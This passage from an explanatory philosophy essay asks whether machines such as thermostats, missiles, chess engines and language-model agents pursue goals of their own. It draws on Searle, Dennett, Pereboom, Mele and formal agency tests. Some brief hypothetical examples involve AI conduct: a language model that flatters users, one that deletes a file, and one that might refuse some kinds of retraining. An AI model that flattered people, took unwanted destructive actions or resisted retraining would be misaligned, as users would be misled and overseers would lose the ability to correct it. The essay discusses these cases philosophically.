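Farnsworth (2017), in *Can a Robot Have Free Will?*, similarly requires that a system with free will be a "Kantian whole", meaning that each of its parts depends on the whole for its existence. His model is a set of chemical reactions that makes its own catalysts, the substances that help reactions along. In a pond rich in A and B, for example, A and B combine into C with the help of D, and A and C combine into D with the help of C. The set thus makes both its catalysts, C and D, from the two raw materials. A Mars rover does not make its own parts. People gathered its materials, assembled it and programmed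 its goal, so Farnsworth classes it as a tool, like a very sophisticated hammer. He adds that the rover and its design team, taken together, seem to meet the condition.

Farnsworth requires self-construction partly to answer the philosopher Galen Strawson, who argued that nobody can have free will in the deepest sense without being the cause of themselves. Self-construction probably does not answer him, because a bacterium begins as half of another bacterium, and Farnsworth accepts that organisms inherit their overriding goal from evolution and do not choose it. If an inherited goal can be an organism's own, the rover's goal cannot be disqualified merely because it came from elsewhere. The objection has to be that the rover does not build or maintain itself. Farnsworth presents this as the main obstacle for present-day robots, and he does not think free will requires consciousness.

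### Borrowed meaning

John Searle, best known for arguing that a computer could manipulate Chinese symbols without understanding Chinese, had a different reason for thinking that a machine's goals belong to its users. It concerned intentionality, which in philosophy means being about something. A person's thirst is about water, whatever anyone else thinks. The French sentence "J'ai soif" ("I am thirsty") is about thirst only because French speakers use it that way. Searle called the first kind of intentionality intrinsic (many writers call it original) and the second derived. When we say that a dry lawn is thirsty, we are only speaking as if it had a mental state.

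A chess engine's values seem to be derived in this sense. If another game had exactly the same structure as chess, the engine could play it with no change to its circuits, and nothing inside would determine which game the numbers were about. The argument applies less well to a missile. Its crew could agree to read the stored coordinates as the position of a school, but it would still fly to the fuel depot. The people who use the coordinates therefore don't entirely decide what the coordinates do, even if they can decide what to call them.

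Searle regarded the brain as a biological machine, and he allowed that an artefact with the same causal powers might have thoughts of its own. But he denied that running a program could be enough to produce thought. His argument would therefore rule out thought in every future version of Stockfish, however strong, but not in every device that people might build.

Dennett replied that nobody has original intentionality in Searle's sense. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described a vending machine that accepts American quarters. Someone moves it to Panama, where it works just as well with a local coin of the same size and weight. The internal state that used to register a quarter now correctly registers the Panamanian coin, because the machine has a new function. Dennett thought our mental states also get their meaning from function, specifically from the functions that natural selection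 gave to the organs that produce them.

Dennett also imagined a man who wants to be frozen for several centuries and builds a robot to protect him. The robot will have to find energy, avoid danger and perhaps cooperate with other robots. All its projects derive from the man's wish to survive, but it will need to form many he never thought of. Dennett compared the sleeper to our genes and the robot to us. If human purposes are real despite this origin, a machine's purposes can be real even though engineers gave them to it.

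He also did not think that people contain some special ingredient. List quotes his remark that we are "made of mindless robots and nothing else", where "robots" means our cells.

The two origins differ, however, because engineers want things and natural selection doesn't. Dennett relied on the same point when he denied that the past controls us. Searle could say that human purposes are original even though evolution caused them, because a purpose can't be borrowed from something that never had one. Dennett could accept this and still reply that if a process without purposes can produce creatures that have them, then purposes don't have to come from something that already has them, and a machine might acquire some through trial and error.

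### Goals that come from training

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and comes to prefer the actions that lead to more reward. For example, a cleaning robot with a low battery might earn 1 point if it carries on cleaning until it stops. If it goes to the charger instead, it earns nothing at first, but it can then clean for the rest of the day and earn 5 points.

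The program starts with every value at zero. After each step, it moves the value of that step halfway towards the points just earned plus nine tenths of the value of what comes next. On the first trip to the charger, the value of going there stays at zero because the value of what comes next is still zero, but the value of the day's cleaning rises to 2.5. On the second trip, the value of going to the charger rises to half of 0.9 × 2.5, or about 1.1. This is more than carrying on could ever be worth, so from now on the robot will prefer the charger, although nobody programmed it to seek one.

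Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that reinforcement learning produces agents but that supervised learning, in which a program adjusts itself to match the correct answer to each example, does not. Systems trained by either method learn to give certain outputs in response to certain inputs, which meets the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria for agency. But reinforcement learning is also sensitive to what an output is useful for, so it produces systems that exploit the effects of their outputs on their later inputs, as the robot does when it goes to the charger. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, adds that if such a system also searches ahead using a model of its environment, we may reasonably say that it acts for reasons.

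This distinction seems to separate two chess engines that play at a similar level, Leela and Stockfish. Both search ahead, but Leela learned largely from games against itself, while Stockfish's developers trained its network to match scores for individual positions, which is supervised learning. It would be odd if only Leela were an agent, since an opponent might be unable to tell which engine she was playing. Perhaps agency depends on how an engine came to have its preferences, but then watching it play is not enough to establish that it is an agent.

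The obvious objection is that engineers chose the robot's rewards and could have trained it to spread dust instead, but people did not choose what rewards them either. We find sugar pleasant because it fed our ancestors, and Butlin notes that the mainstream view in psychology and neuroscience treats people as reinforcement learners too. Jonas offers the better objection that sugar feeds the person who enjoys it, while a robot with no points is in no worse condition than one with a thousand. Reinforcement learning can give a machine goals that nobody wrote into it, such as reaching the charger, but it does not by itself make failure bad for the machine.

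### Settling what happens

Helen Steward's argument could exclude even a machine that had something to lose. In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), she holds that to act is to settle something. Before a cat jumps down from a wall, it is not settled which side it will land on, and the cat settles this by jumping. Steward counts many animals as agents. They can move their bodies, they have some kind of point of view and at least simple wants and perceptions, and within limits it is up to them how they move. She argues roughly as follows:

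1. When an agent acts, it settles whether certain movements of its body occur.
2. Nothing can settle a matter that is already settled.
3. If determinism is true, the remote past and the laws of nature have already settled everything.
4. So if determinism is true, there are no agents.

Most incompatibilists think determinism would rule out free will or responsibility, but Steward thinks it would rule out action itself, in cats as well as people. She has no doubt that agents exist, so she concludes that determinism is false.

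Steward's earlier paper on Dennett already showed this disagreement. Dennett's invented critic, Conrad, objects that real avoidance means changing something that was going to happen. Dennett answers that a baseball was never really going to hit someone who ducks, because the sight of it caused him to duck. Steward accepted for the sake of argument that a deterministic world can contain real avoiders, but she warned that this premise might be wrong.

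Compatibilists can defend settling in the way that Dennett defended ducking. Step 2 is most convincing when something else has already settled the matter. If two people signed a contract yesterday that settles who owns a house, signing another copy today doesn't change who owns it. A deterministic chess engine's search, by contrast, does affect the move. If we prevent the search, the engine doesn't choose a move, and if we change the evaluation function, it may choose a different one. The past determines the move only through the search, so it seems reasonable to say that the search, though deterministic, settles the move.

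This makes settling rather easy, since a falling domino would also settle whether the next one falls. Compatibilists therefore have to add something that makes the settling an agent's own, such as beliefs and desires or the capacity to respond to reasons. Steward would reply that neither the domino nor the search settles anything, because whatever settles a matter must have the power to refrain at the time it acts. Anyone who thinks Austin could have holed his putt only if more than one future was physically open will probably agree with her.

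Even if Steward is right, her argument does not single out machines. It rules out agency for people too if the world is deterministic, and it does not rule out a machine merely for being one if the world contains real chance. A chess program attached to a Geiger counter would still not be an agent, since the counter would settle the move. But Steward thinks that in an animal the whole creature can influence what its parts do, and perhaps engineers could organise a machine in the same way. It is also an open question whether animals' nervous systems use physical chance as her view seems to require.

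### A robot that repairs itself

Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, describes an imaginary robot that would be a good test of these arguments, although he is writing about consciousness, not agency. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela used "autopoiesis" for the way a living system continually makes its own parts and maintains its boundary. The robot is solar-powered and moves towards light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart if the power fails. When it detects a fault, it orders a spare part, checks that the part is compatible and installs it. It has three central processors and can eject one that goes wrong.

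The robot depends on deliveries, but Schwitzgebel points out that people also depend on vitamins their bodies cannot make, and sometimes order them online. He sees no obstacle in principle to building such a robot with ordinary engineering.

The robot's movements would help keep it in existence, and its standard of success would not depend on what its builders wanted. Even if they had built it to advertise solar panels, installing a ruinous part would be a failure because it would threaten the robot's survival. The robot comes close to meeting the requirements of Barandiaran and colleagues, though they might object if a central program did all the regulating, since they want the whole system to be involved. They might also object if the robot's parts could last on a shelf without upkeep. Schwitzgebel suggests putting the robot in an acidic place, where it would have to keep renewing its shell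 with lacquer.

Suppose the robot pays for its spare parts by playing chess online, using Stockfish. A copy of Stockfish on a laptop would play the same moves. If agency depends on self-maintenance, the robot acts when it takes a queen but the laptop does not when it makes the same move, which is a strange result. Self-maintenance seems to explain why a move would matter to the player, but this may be different from explaining what makes the move an action.

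Building the robot would not refute other critics. Jonas thought that need had an inner side, Searle could say that the robot merely runs a program that keeps its parts in order, and Steward would ask whether it settles anything. But building it would show that a manufactured thing's continued existence can depend on what it does. Someone could respond by calling the robot alive, which would save the claim that only living things are agents, but that claim would no longer exclude machines.

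### The verdict on the six cases

| Case | Does what it does keep it in existence? | Its goal, in Searle's terms | Does it settle anything, in Steward's sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle bullet | No | None of its own | No |
| Thermostat | No | Derived from the householder | No |
| Homing missile | No, and a hit destroys it | Derived from designers and crew | No |
| Chess engine | No | Derived from programmers and players | No |
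| Language-model agent | Only through people who find it useful | Derived, though Butlin's argument may apply | Not if its program is deterministic |
| Human adult | Yes | Original | Yes, which requires determinism to be false |

Butlin's argument may apply to the language-model agent because developers usually train it with reinforcement learning after training it on text. The agent could also be said to maintain itself indirectly. Schwitzgebel suggests that one could make a similar case for his desktop computer, which, by acting on him, sometimes causes replacement parts to be installed. A useful agent may likewise lead a company to buy more chips and electricity for it. But the company does the maintaining and can choose to stop. The agent is therefore more like Farnsworth's rover, since only the agent and the company together would come close to being a self-maintaining system.

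## Whether being designed by others takes control away

Even a robot that repairs itself has its goals because somebody built it to have them. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä argue that this could be enough to stop it from being a moral agent. For the sake of argument, they grant future robots consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their values. They still think these robots would not be responsible for their actions, because engineers gave them their characters, which seems closer to brainwashing than to growing up.

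The comparison comes from a debate about human free will, in which philosophers test compatibilism by imagining people whose values somebody else installed.

### Professor Plum and Ernie

In Derk Pereboom's four-case argument, Professor Plum kills White for selfish reasons. Determinism is true in every case, and Plum's decision always meets the usual compatibilist conditions. It fits his second-order desires, no irresistible desire drives him, and he would have refrained if his reasons had been different in certain ways. The cases differ only in what causes him to reason selfishly.

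| Case | Why Plum reasons selfishly |
|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button just before he starts to deliberate |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life |
| 3 | He grew up in a selfish community that trained him to reason this way |
| 4 | Ordinary causes made him selfish, and nobody manipulated him |

The argument then runs:

1. Plum is not responsible for the killing in Case 1.
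2. Nothing that differs between one case and the next affects his responsibility.
3. So Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either.
4. The best explanation for this is that in every case, causes beyond his control determined his decision.
5. So if determinism is true, nobody is responsible for what they do.

Pereboom uses "responsible" to mean deserving blame simply for having knowingly done wrong, regardless of any good the blame might do. He defends step 2 by asking why it should matter whether the programming happened a few seconds or forty years before the killing.

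In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom makes Case 1 more exact by measuring selfishness in units. The neuroscientists calculate that 15 units are just enough to make Plum decide to kill White, and they induce exactly 15. If Plum had just heard about an unexpectedly large pay rise, the decision would have taken 16 units, so he would have let White live. Plum therefore responds to reasons. Pereboom still thinks Plum is not to blame, because the neuroscientists had correctly calculated that 15 units would be enough that day.

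Alfred Mele's zygote argument moves the designer's work back to before birth. A goddess called Diana knows the whole state of a deterministic universe and its laws. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she assembles a zygote, or fertilised egg, that will grow into a man called Ernie. At the right moment Ernie will deliberate rationally, decide on the action Diana had in mind, and so bring the event about. *Zygote Argument Remixed* gives the argument in Mele's words, which come to this:

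1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote, Ernie is not a free agent and is not responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, no significant difference separates the origin of Ernie's zygote from that of any normal zygote in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out free action and responsibility.

Mele himself doesn't accept the zygote argument's conclusion. Mickelson (2020), in *The Zygote Argument Is Still Invalid*, points out that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, which imply at most that nobody in a deterministic world is free, not that determinism is the reason. For instance, people might lack free will because nobody chooses the self they start with, which would be just as true in a world full of chance.

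Other evidence suggests that determinism is not what makes these stories disturbing. In *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, De Marco and Cyr (2024) describe versions in which the victim has a small chance of fainting just before the decision. Determinism no longer holds, but the victim still seems blameless. They also report a dilemma from the philosopher Stephen Kearns. If manipulation itself removes responsibility, then Plum differs from the rest of us, and step 2 is false. If it doesn't, the argument should work equally well without a manipulator, but Kearns thinks the stories lose their force once the manipulator is gone.

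### Two ways to reply, and what they imply for machines

Some compatibilists accept that Plum and Ernie are responsible. *Artificial Moral Agency*, a thesis on whether machines could be responsible, quotes Frankfurt's view that "it is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts". On this view, a manipulator could create a free agent.

Michael McKenna runs Pereboom's argument backwards. He starts from Case 4, where someone who has not yet taken sides has no decisive reason to say that Plum isn't responsible. If none of the differences between the cases matter, the same person should be equally undecided about Case 1. This reversal is fair because step 2 works in both directions, but it produces a stalemate. It also requires us to doubt what seemed obvious in Case 1, that a man whose brain somebody has just tampered with isn't responsible. McKenna supports his argument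 with real people, such as some new parents and religious converts, whose values change drastically without their planning it.

If Frankfurt and McKenna are right, having a designer does not count against a machine's freedom, but the machine must still have whatever else freedom requires. A chess engine would fail Frankfurt's test because it has no preference about which of its desires moves it. Suppose that lightning struck a scrapyard and by chance assembled a working homing missile. Although it would steer as well as any other missile and have no designer, nobody would blame it for hitting an airliner. So something other than design must explain why ordinary missiles are not responsible. Plum and Ernie are different because, by stipulation, they meet every other condition.

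Fischer and Ravizza reply that guidance control requires a certain history, in which an agent comes to own the mechanism behind her actions by taking responsibility for it. She has to see that her choices affect the world, and accept that other people may fairly praise or resent her for how she uses the mechanism. Both beliefs must be appropriately based on her evidence. A child scolded for breaking a vase is learning to see herself this way, though she need not put it into words.

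Fischer therefore holds that when the neuroscientists press the button, the process that leads to the killing is not Plum's own. When they only programmed him at the start of his life, Fischer sees no reason why the resulting way of reasoning should not be his. Pereboom answers that a man who behaves badly after hearing that his team has lost still owns his reasoning, and that the button is no more intrusive than the news. If every momentary influence took away ownership, we would have to excuse many people who behave badly because something has upset them.

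The ownership condition excludes the missile and the chess engine because they have never taken responsibility for anything, but it would not exclude a machine merely because somebody had built it. A language model can write that it takes full responsibility for deleting a file, but if it writes this only because its developers rewarded apologies, the statement does not rest on evidence about what it did. A model that found the deletion in its own records, accepted the complaint and checked more carefully from then on would come closer to meeting the condition, though its developers might have trained it to do all this. Fischer admits that a manipulator could also cause a person to meet the condition, and Pereboom regards this as a threat to the theory.

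Hakli and Mäkelä use a stricter condition from Mele. A value is compelled if a person could not get rid of it and did not arrange to have it, and she is not autonomous when she acts on it. They argue that learning does not free a robot from such values, because the robot needs a goal, such as a reward function, before it will learn anything, and it cannot discard the one its engineers gave it. They contrast the robot with an imagined soldier's son who grows up to kill for money, becomes disgusted with himself and ends up as a peace activist.

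However, they also say that the source of a compelled value need not be an agent. In that case, a baby's dislike of pain seems compelled too, and most of what she later learns to value will depend on it. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that the kind of influence is what matters, but they do not say clearly which kind separates people from robots. *Artificial Moral Agency* objects that their reply is aimed at incompatibilists, although many compatibilists also think that designed agents can be responsible. The peace activist example suggests a better answer, that people can lose almost any particular value, even one they grew up with. This could be true of some robots and not others.

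### Four things a maker can do to a machine

These replies mostly concern responsibility. If we ask only who controls what a machine does, the answer depends on how its maker is involved.

The designers and crew of a homing missile decide what it will pursue. After launch they do nothing more, and the missile corrects its own course. Their choice doesn't take away its control of the flight, because without a goal it would have nothing to steer towards, but the missile has no control over which goal it has.

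When a human operator steers a missile, blindfolding her stops it from following the target, even though its fins still work. So she controls its course. The missile may still control something smaller, such as holding its fins at the angle she ordered when air pushes against them.

Buckareff argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that direct manipulation takes away more than a person's freedom, because a process that runs through the manipulator is not an exercise of the victim's agency at all. Pereboom accepts that constant manipulation makes it doubtful whether Plum owns his actions, and in his version the neuroscientists press the button only once.

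Eddy Nahmias suspected that readers still imagine the neuroscientists steering Plum. They may assume that if Plum had been kinder, the neuroscientists would have made him more selfish to compensate. Pereboom therefore stipulates that their equipment cannot produce more than 15 units. The neuroscientists are then more like a marksman than an operator, because they cause Plum's decision but could not have corrected for the pay rise. Readers who now feel less sure that Plum is innocent were probably reacting to the steering they had imagined.

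**Overriding a decision.** Many chess programs can use an opening book, a stored list of moves for familiar early positions. As long as the position is in the book, the program plays the stored move without searching. If a search would have valued a knight move at 0.4 and a bishop move at 0.3, but the book lists the bishop move, the book overrides the engine's evaluation.

We can test how much of a game the program's search controls by changing its evaluation function. The moves from the opening book will stay the same, but many of the later ones will change. If the book supplies 12 of the program's 40 moves, the search controls the other 28. The search does not control a book move even when it would have selected the same one, because the program would have played that move whatever the search selected. If we count the book as part of the program, the program still responds to its opponent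 in the opening, but it does so by looking up an answer that somebody else worked out.

Developers can change a system's goals after building it. Suppose they find that a language model flatters its users. They train it further, rewarding frank answers, then test it and repeat the training until they are satisfied. Over several months, they are running a feedback loop in which the tests measure the model's character and the training corrects it. By Dennett's definition, this is a great deal of control, because they can drive the model into many different states according to what they want. They may control it more fully than the operator controls her missile, even though they rarely intervene while it is working.

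Mele describes a human case that resembles retraining. Beth is a philosopher who values many things above philosophy. Her dean wants her to be like Ann, a colleague who works twelve hours a day and loves it, so he hires brainwashers to replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it and approves of her new life when she reflects on it. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not.

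Beth may lose autonomy because her values are replaced suddenly, not because the dean planned it. De Marco and Cyr describe a similar case in which a freak electromagnetic storm turns a gentle woman into a murderer overnight, and she seems as blameless as a victim of brainwashers. It's harder to say what a language model loses when retraining replaces its values, because its earlier values also came from training. Mele's condition allows for changes that people arrange for themselves, as when an addict pays for treatment. A model would have a part in forming its own character if it could ask for some kinds of retraining and refuse others, but not if it merely received whatever training its developers chose.

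### The puppet and the programmer's foresight

A puppet moves only while somebody pulls its strings, but a chess engine keeps playing while its programmer is asleep. A wind-up toy also keeps walking after its owner has left the room. Unlike the toy, which will walk straight off the edge of a table, the engine changes its move when the position changes.

| Machine | Can do its task with nobody operating it | Adjusts to what is happening |
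|---|---|---|
| Puppet | No | Only through the puppeteer |
| Wind-up toy | Yes | No |
| Operator-steered missile | No | Mostly through the operator |
| Homing missile | Yes | Yes |
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes |

The engine therefore controls its moves in a sense that a puppet does not, even though its programmers chose what it plays for.

In *Defeating manipulation arguments*, Deery and Nahmias develop a similar idea into a theory about people. They define the causal source of an action as the earlier factor whose connection with the action holds most firmly when other things change. For an ordinary person in a deterministic world, this may be something in her own mind, while for Plum it is the neuroscientists' intention. For the chess engine, the programmers' wish to build a winning program best explains why it plays to win, but its search and evaluation best explain why it moved a bishop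 and not a knight.

*Artificial Moral Agency* concludes from this theory that design usually takes away a machine's autonomy, but need not if engineers let a process like evolution produce the machine. Oddly, this seems to imply that engineers could make a machine more autonomous by leaving its goals to chance.

A chess programmer usually cannot predict her engine's next move, whereas Diana foresees everything Ernie will do. Deery and Nahmias, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, argue that in any world with laws like ours, determinism does not make perfect prediction possible, and that this undermines the manipulation argument. But the victim who might faint still seems blameless, even though nobody could have been certain what she would do, so the manipulation stories may not depend on perfect foresight.

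On a small scale, a programmer can even do what Diana does. Suppose two chess programs play each other and the random seed fixes the whole game, as in Taylor and Dennett's example. The programmer wants White to sacrifice its queen on move 30. If this happens with one seed in 200, she will need to try about 200 seeds on average to find one that works. She then starts the official game with that seed. In another room, someone happens to start the same programs with the same seed, knowing nothing about the planned sacrifice.

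White searches the same positions in both games and sacrifices its queen because the search ranks that move highest. It has as much control over the move in the planned game as in the accidental one. The only difference is that the programmer deserves some credit for the sacrifice in the game she planned. This supports Frankfurt and McKenna, at least about control, but someone who thinks Ernie is not free can reply that White is not free in either game.

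Foresight alone does not give anyone control, because a spectator with a copy of White and its seed can know the next move without being able to change it. Makers also do not need to foresee each step to get the result they want. A missile's crew cannot predict its turns without knowing how the target will fly, but they may be confident that it will hit, because feedback will correct for the target's movements. Stockfish's developers can be sure that it will beat a human champion without knowing which moves it will play. A machine's unpredictable moves are therefore weak evidence that it is free of its makers' control. List and Dennett both deny that free will requires unpredictability.

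### Upbringing

Huoranszki, in *Physical Determinism, Zygote-Manipulation and Responsible Agency*, accepts that people do not control the formation of their own zygotes and that somebody else might. He argues that this undermines their responsibility only in exceptional conditions. List observes that a judge does not ask whether a defendant controlled the whole process that formed his character, because by that standard nobody could be guilty of anything.

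Parents also do most of the things that makers do to machines. They guide a child's hand as she learns to write, pull her back when she decides to run into the road, and spend years trying to change what she wants. If this kind of upbringing permanently took away a person's control, no adult would have control.

One difference is how much of the result the maker's purpose explains. According to *Artificial Moral Agency*, someone who altered one gene in a zygote to protect the future child from cancer would not have designed a person, because that purpose would explain very little of what the child did in life. The purpose of winning at chess explains nearly everything Stockfish does. The thesis also discusses the philosopher Bartek Chomanski's imaginary artificial servants, whose programmers make them find their deepest fulfilment in attending to human needs. The servants could reflect on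 their desires and would still be very unlikely to choose another career, whereas parents who hope for a child like that rarely get one.

Parents also lose their power over a child as she grows up. She notices what they are trying to do, argues with them and eventually leaves home, and they can't return her to an earlier state. The developers of a language model can do almost exactly that, as long as they keep the old versions and run the model on their own computers. The makers of a probe on its way to another star could not correct it in time, so it would be more like a grown child in this respect, though much simpler.

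## What tests and experiments show about which machines pursue goals

We cannot tell from a machine's history whether it is pursuing a goal now. List would decide by asking whether agency best explains the machine's behaviour, but he leaves us to judge which explanation is best. Several groups of computer scientists have tried to replace that judgement with a calculation or an experiment. Others have looked inside chess networks to find out whether the networks work out future moves before choosing one.

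### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of predicting a system. A device description is a rule that leads from inputs to outputs. An agent description names something that the system is trying to maximise. One can describe any system in either way, so they calculate which kind of description makes the observed behaviour more probable. If we start with no preference between the two, Bayes' rule gives

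P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability that the agent descriptions, taken together, assign to the behaviour, and D is the probability that the device descriptions assign to it.

They tested this on a simulated triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle chooses each step based on what is in front of it and which way it last moved. There are six kinds of square and four directions, so a rule must specify a step for each of 24 combinations, and there are about 10¹⁴ such rules. Described as an agent, the triangle heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with occasional mistakes. The figures below are negative logarithms of the probabilities, so a lower figure means a better description.

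| What the triangle does | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

The gap of 6.85 means that the straight path is about 940 times as probable under the agent descriptions as under the device descriptions. The random path has a calculated 92% probability of coming from a device, although neither kind of description predicts it well.

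The result depends on which descriptions are compared. In another run, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device description scored 64.5, where lower is better. The agent description scored 92.1 with a single fixed goal, but 30.3 when the goal could change along the way. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device. We might describe it as wanting to avoid walls, but that was not one of the four goals on the list.

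Orseau and colleagues also discuss some of Dennett's examples informally. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws describe its fall better. The thermostat is a borderline case because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set point" are about equally simple. The homing missile also seems to be close to the border, since its guidance law and "hit the target" each fit on one line. They think there is a strong case for describing the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as an agent, even without any search. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of numbers, far longer than "it wants to win".

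This is nearly the opposite of List's conclusion about the chess computer, and the mathematics helps explain the disagreement. To cover every possible device, Orseau and colleagues suggest writing each rule as a computer program and halving its weight for every extra bit of length. But one short program can take any goal and work out how to reach it, so adding that program turns any agent description into a device description. If the program is 1,000 bits long, the agent description can never be favoured over the device description by more than a factor of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider penalising computing time as well. Planning then lowers the weight of device descriptions but not of agent descriptions, so almost everything may look like an agent unless goals are also penalised more heavily.

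For a chess engine, "play the move with the highest value" is a short rule only if we leave out the search that finds the value. Whether the engine counts as an agent or a device may therefore depend partly on whether we include that search when we measure the rule's length.

### What happens when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that the comparison of agents and devices relies on observed behaviour, and so might classify a rock as an agent if it happened to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. Judged only by what it does, the rock is perfect at reducing the flow of water. The paper adds that the comparison can show little when a system makes only one simple choice, because "it goes left" is already as short as a description can be.

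"Discovering Agents" proposes that an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their example of a system that passes is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can set off left or right, but the floor is icy, so it arrives on the side it chose with a probability of only 0.75. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse sets off to the right, its chance of getting the cheese is

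0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it sets off to the left, its chance is 0.3. Now suppose the ice gets so bad that the mouse arrives on the side it chose only a quarter of the time. The two figures change places, and a mouse that has learned about the ice should set off to the left in order to end up on the right.

Kenton and colleagues then use further changes to find out what the mouse wants. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, a mouse that wants cheese will stop adjusting to the ice, because it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. If its choice no longer has any effect at all, it should also stop responding to where the cheese is. A system that kept responding would be reacting directly to the cheese rather than acting for the sake of a result.

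The thermostat fails this test. Suppose its set point is 20 °C, the room is at 17 °C, and somebody has altered the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat turns the heater on because the room is too cold, and leaves it on when the temperature drops to 16 °C. A system that adapted would turn the heater off and run it only when the room was above 20 °C. The thermostat passes Powers's test because that test disturbs the temperature but doesn't change what the heater does.

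Kenton and colleagues point out that the answer changes if we count the designer as part of the system. Designers who had known about the heater would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent. This is correct, but the designer would pass the test without the thermostat. A rock and the plumber who chose it to fit a pipe would also pass together, because the plumber would have chosen a bigger rock for a wider pipe. Including the designer is a good way to explain where the thermostat's apparent purpose came from, which is why Kenton and colleagues do it, but it does not make the thermostat itself an agent.

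A thermostat that adapts by itself would be easy to build. It could run the heater for ten minutes, check whether the room has become warmer, and reverse its rule if it hasn't. This thermostat would meet the definition, at least for this change, though most people would probably consider it only a slightly better thermostat.

The homing missile fails the test for the same reason as the ordinary thermostat. If someone connected the missile's fins backwards, each correction would make the line of sight turn faster, and the missile would steer harder in the wrong direction.

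The chess engine is a less clear case. Suppose a new rule makes a capturing piece disappear along with the piece it takes. Taking a pawn with the queen used to gain one point and now loses eight. If a programmer updates the part of the engine that works out the results of moves, the engine will find the loss at once and stop making such captures, even though its goal and its method of choosing are unchanged. If nobody updates that part, the engine will keep trading its queen for pawns.

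So we have to decide whether the programmer has informed the engine of the new rule or redesigned the engine. Kenton and colleagues require that the system be able to learn of the change. People meet this requirement easily because we can tell them. Most programs trained by reinforcement learning cannot learn of a change after training ends, so Kenton and colleagues regard the training process as the agent and hold that the finished program generally is not one.

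Their method also has trouble counting agents. A common kind of learning program has one part that estimates how much reward each action will bring and another that acts on the estimates. The method counts this program as two agents when it is described in detail, but as one when it is described more coarsely. It also wrongly counts a human and a robot as a single agent when they share exactly the same goal. Kenton and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer only under certain assumptions, including that every agent responds to each change in the best possible way, which real people often fail to do.

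### How strongly a system pursues a goal

An agent that usually achieves its goal seems more goal-directed than one that only sometimes does, and a yes-or-no test cannot record the difference. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) define a score for goal-directedness. Like Orseau and colleagues, they start from Dennett's intentional stance.

Their mouse sees whether the cheese is to its left or its right and walks towards it 80% of the time. To calculate its score, they first work out how a mouse that wanted cheese would behave at every level of competence, from random walking to perfection, and assume nothing else about it. In this simple case, a mouse of competence β walks towards the cheese with probability

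p = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

Then they pick the level that predicts the real mouse best, and measure how much better that prediction is than a blind guess among the n available actions:

score = average of [ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1/n)]

The best prediction here is p = 0.8. The average logarithm is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50, and a blind guess between two directions gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always walks towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that walks at random scores zero. A mouse that always walks *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

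A system always scores zero for a goal that it cannot affect, and the score does not change if we measure the value of the cheese in different units. Scores for successive decisions add up. A chess engine that finds the only best move out of 30, forty times in a row, scores 40 × ln 30, or about 136. A thermostat that makes the only correct choice between on and off 200 times in a row scores 200 × ln 2, or about 139. The thermostat scores higher, but nobody would conclude that it is more purposeful. As MacDermott and colleagues explain, the score measures how much evidence we have that a system is pursuing a goal rather than acting at random, and a long record of easy choices can supply as much evidence as a short record of hard ones.

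In a small experiment, a simulated walker crossed a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top, and wind pushed it an extra square towards the edge 30% of the time. As the researchers made more of its steps random, its score fell towards zero. When they kept its choices perfect but enlarged the target area, its score for the goal of reaching the target also fell, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying. But when the method could choose the goal that fitted best, the score stayed high. The walker always went to the nearest part of the target, so it behaved just like a walker whose goal was to reach only those squares. The method therefore leaves Scheffler's problem of rival goals unsolved.

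The score also depends heavily on what we measure. Any program that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing exactly the outputs it produces, so MacDermott and colleagues think there is little point in scoring a language model on the text it writes. Experimenters have to choose some result of the text instead, such as whether a repaired program works, and a low score may only mean that they chose the wrong result. Two almost identical systems can also get very different scores if one early choice takes them into different surroundings.

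*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises conceptual and technical objections to this definition and to attempts to find goals in a system's internal states. It concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations with many interacting systems.

### Whether agency depends on a point of view

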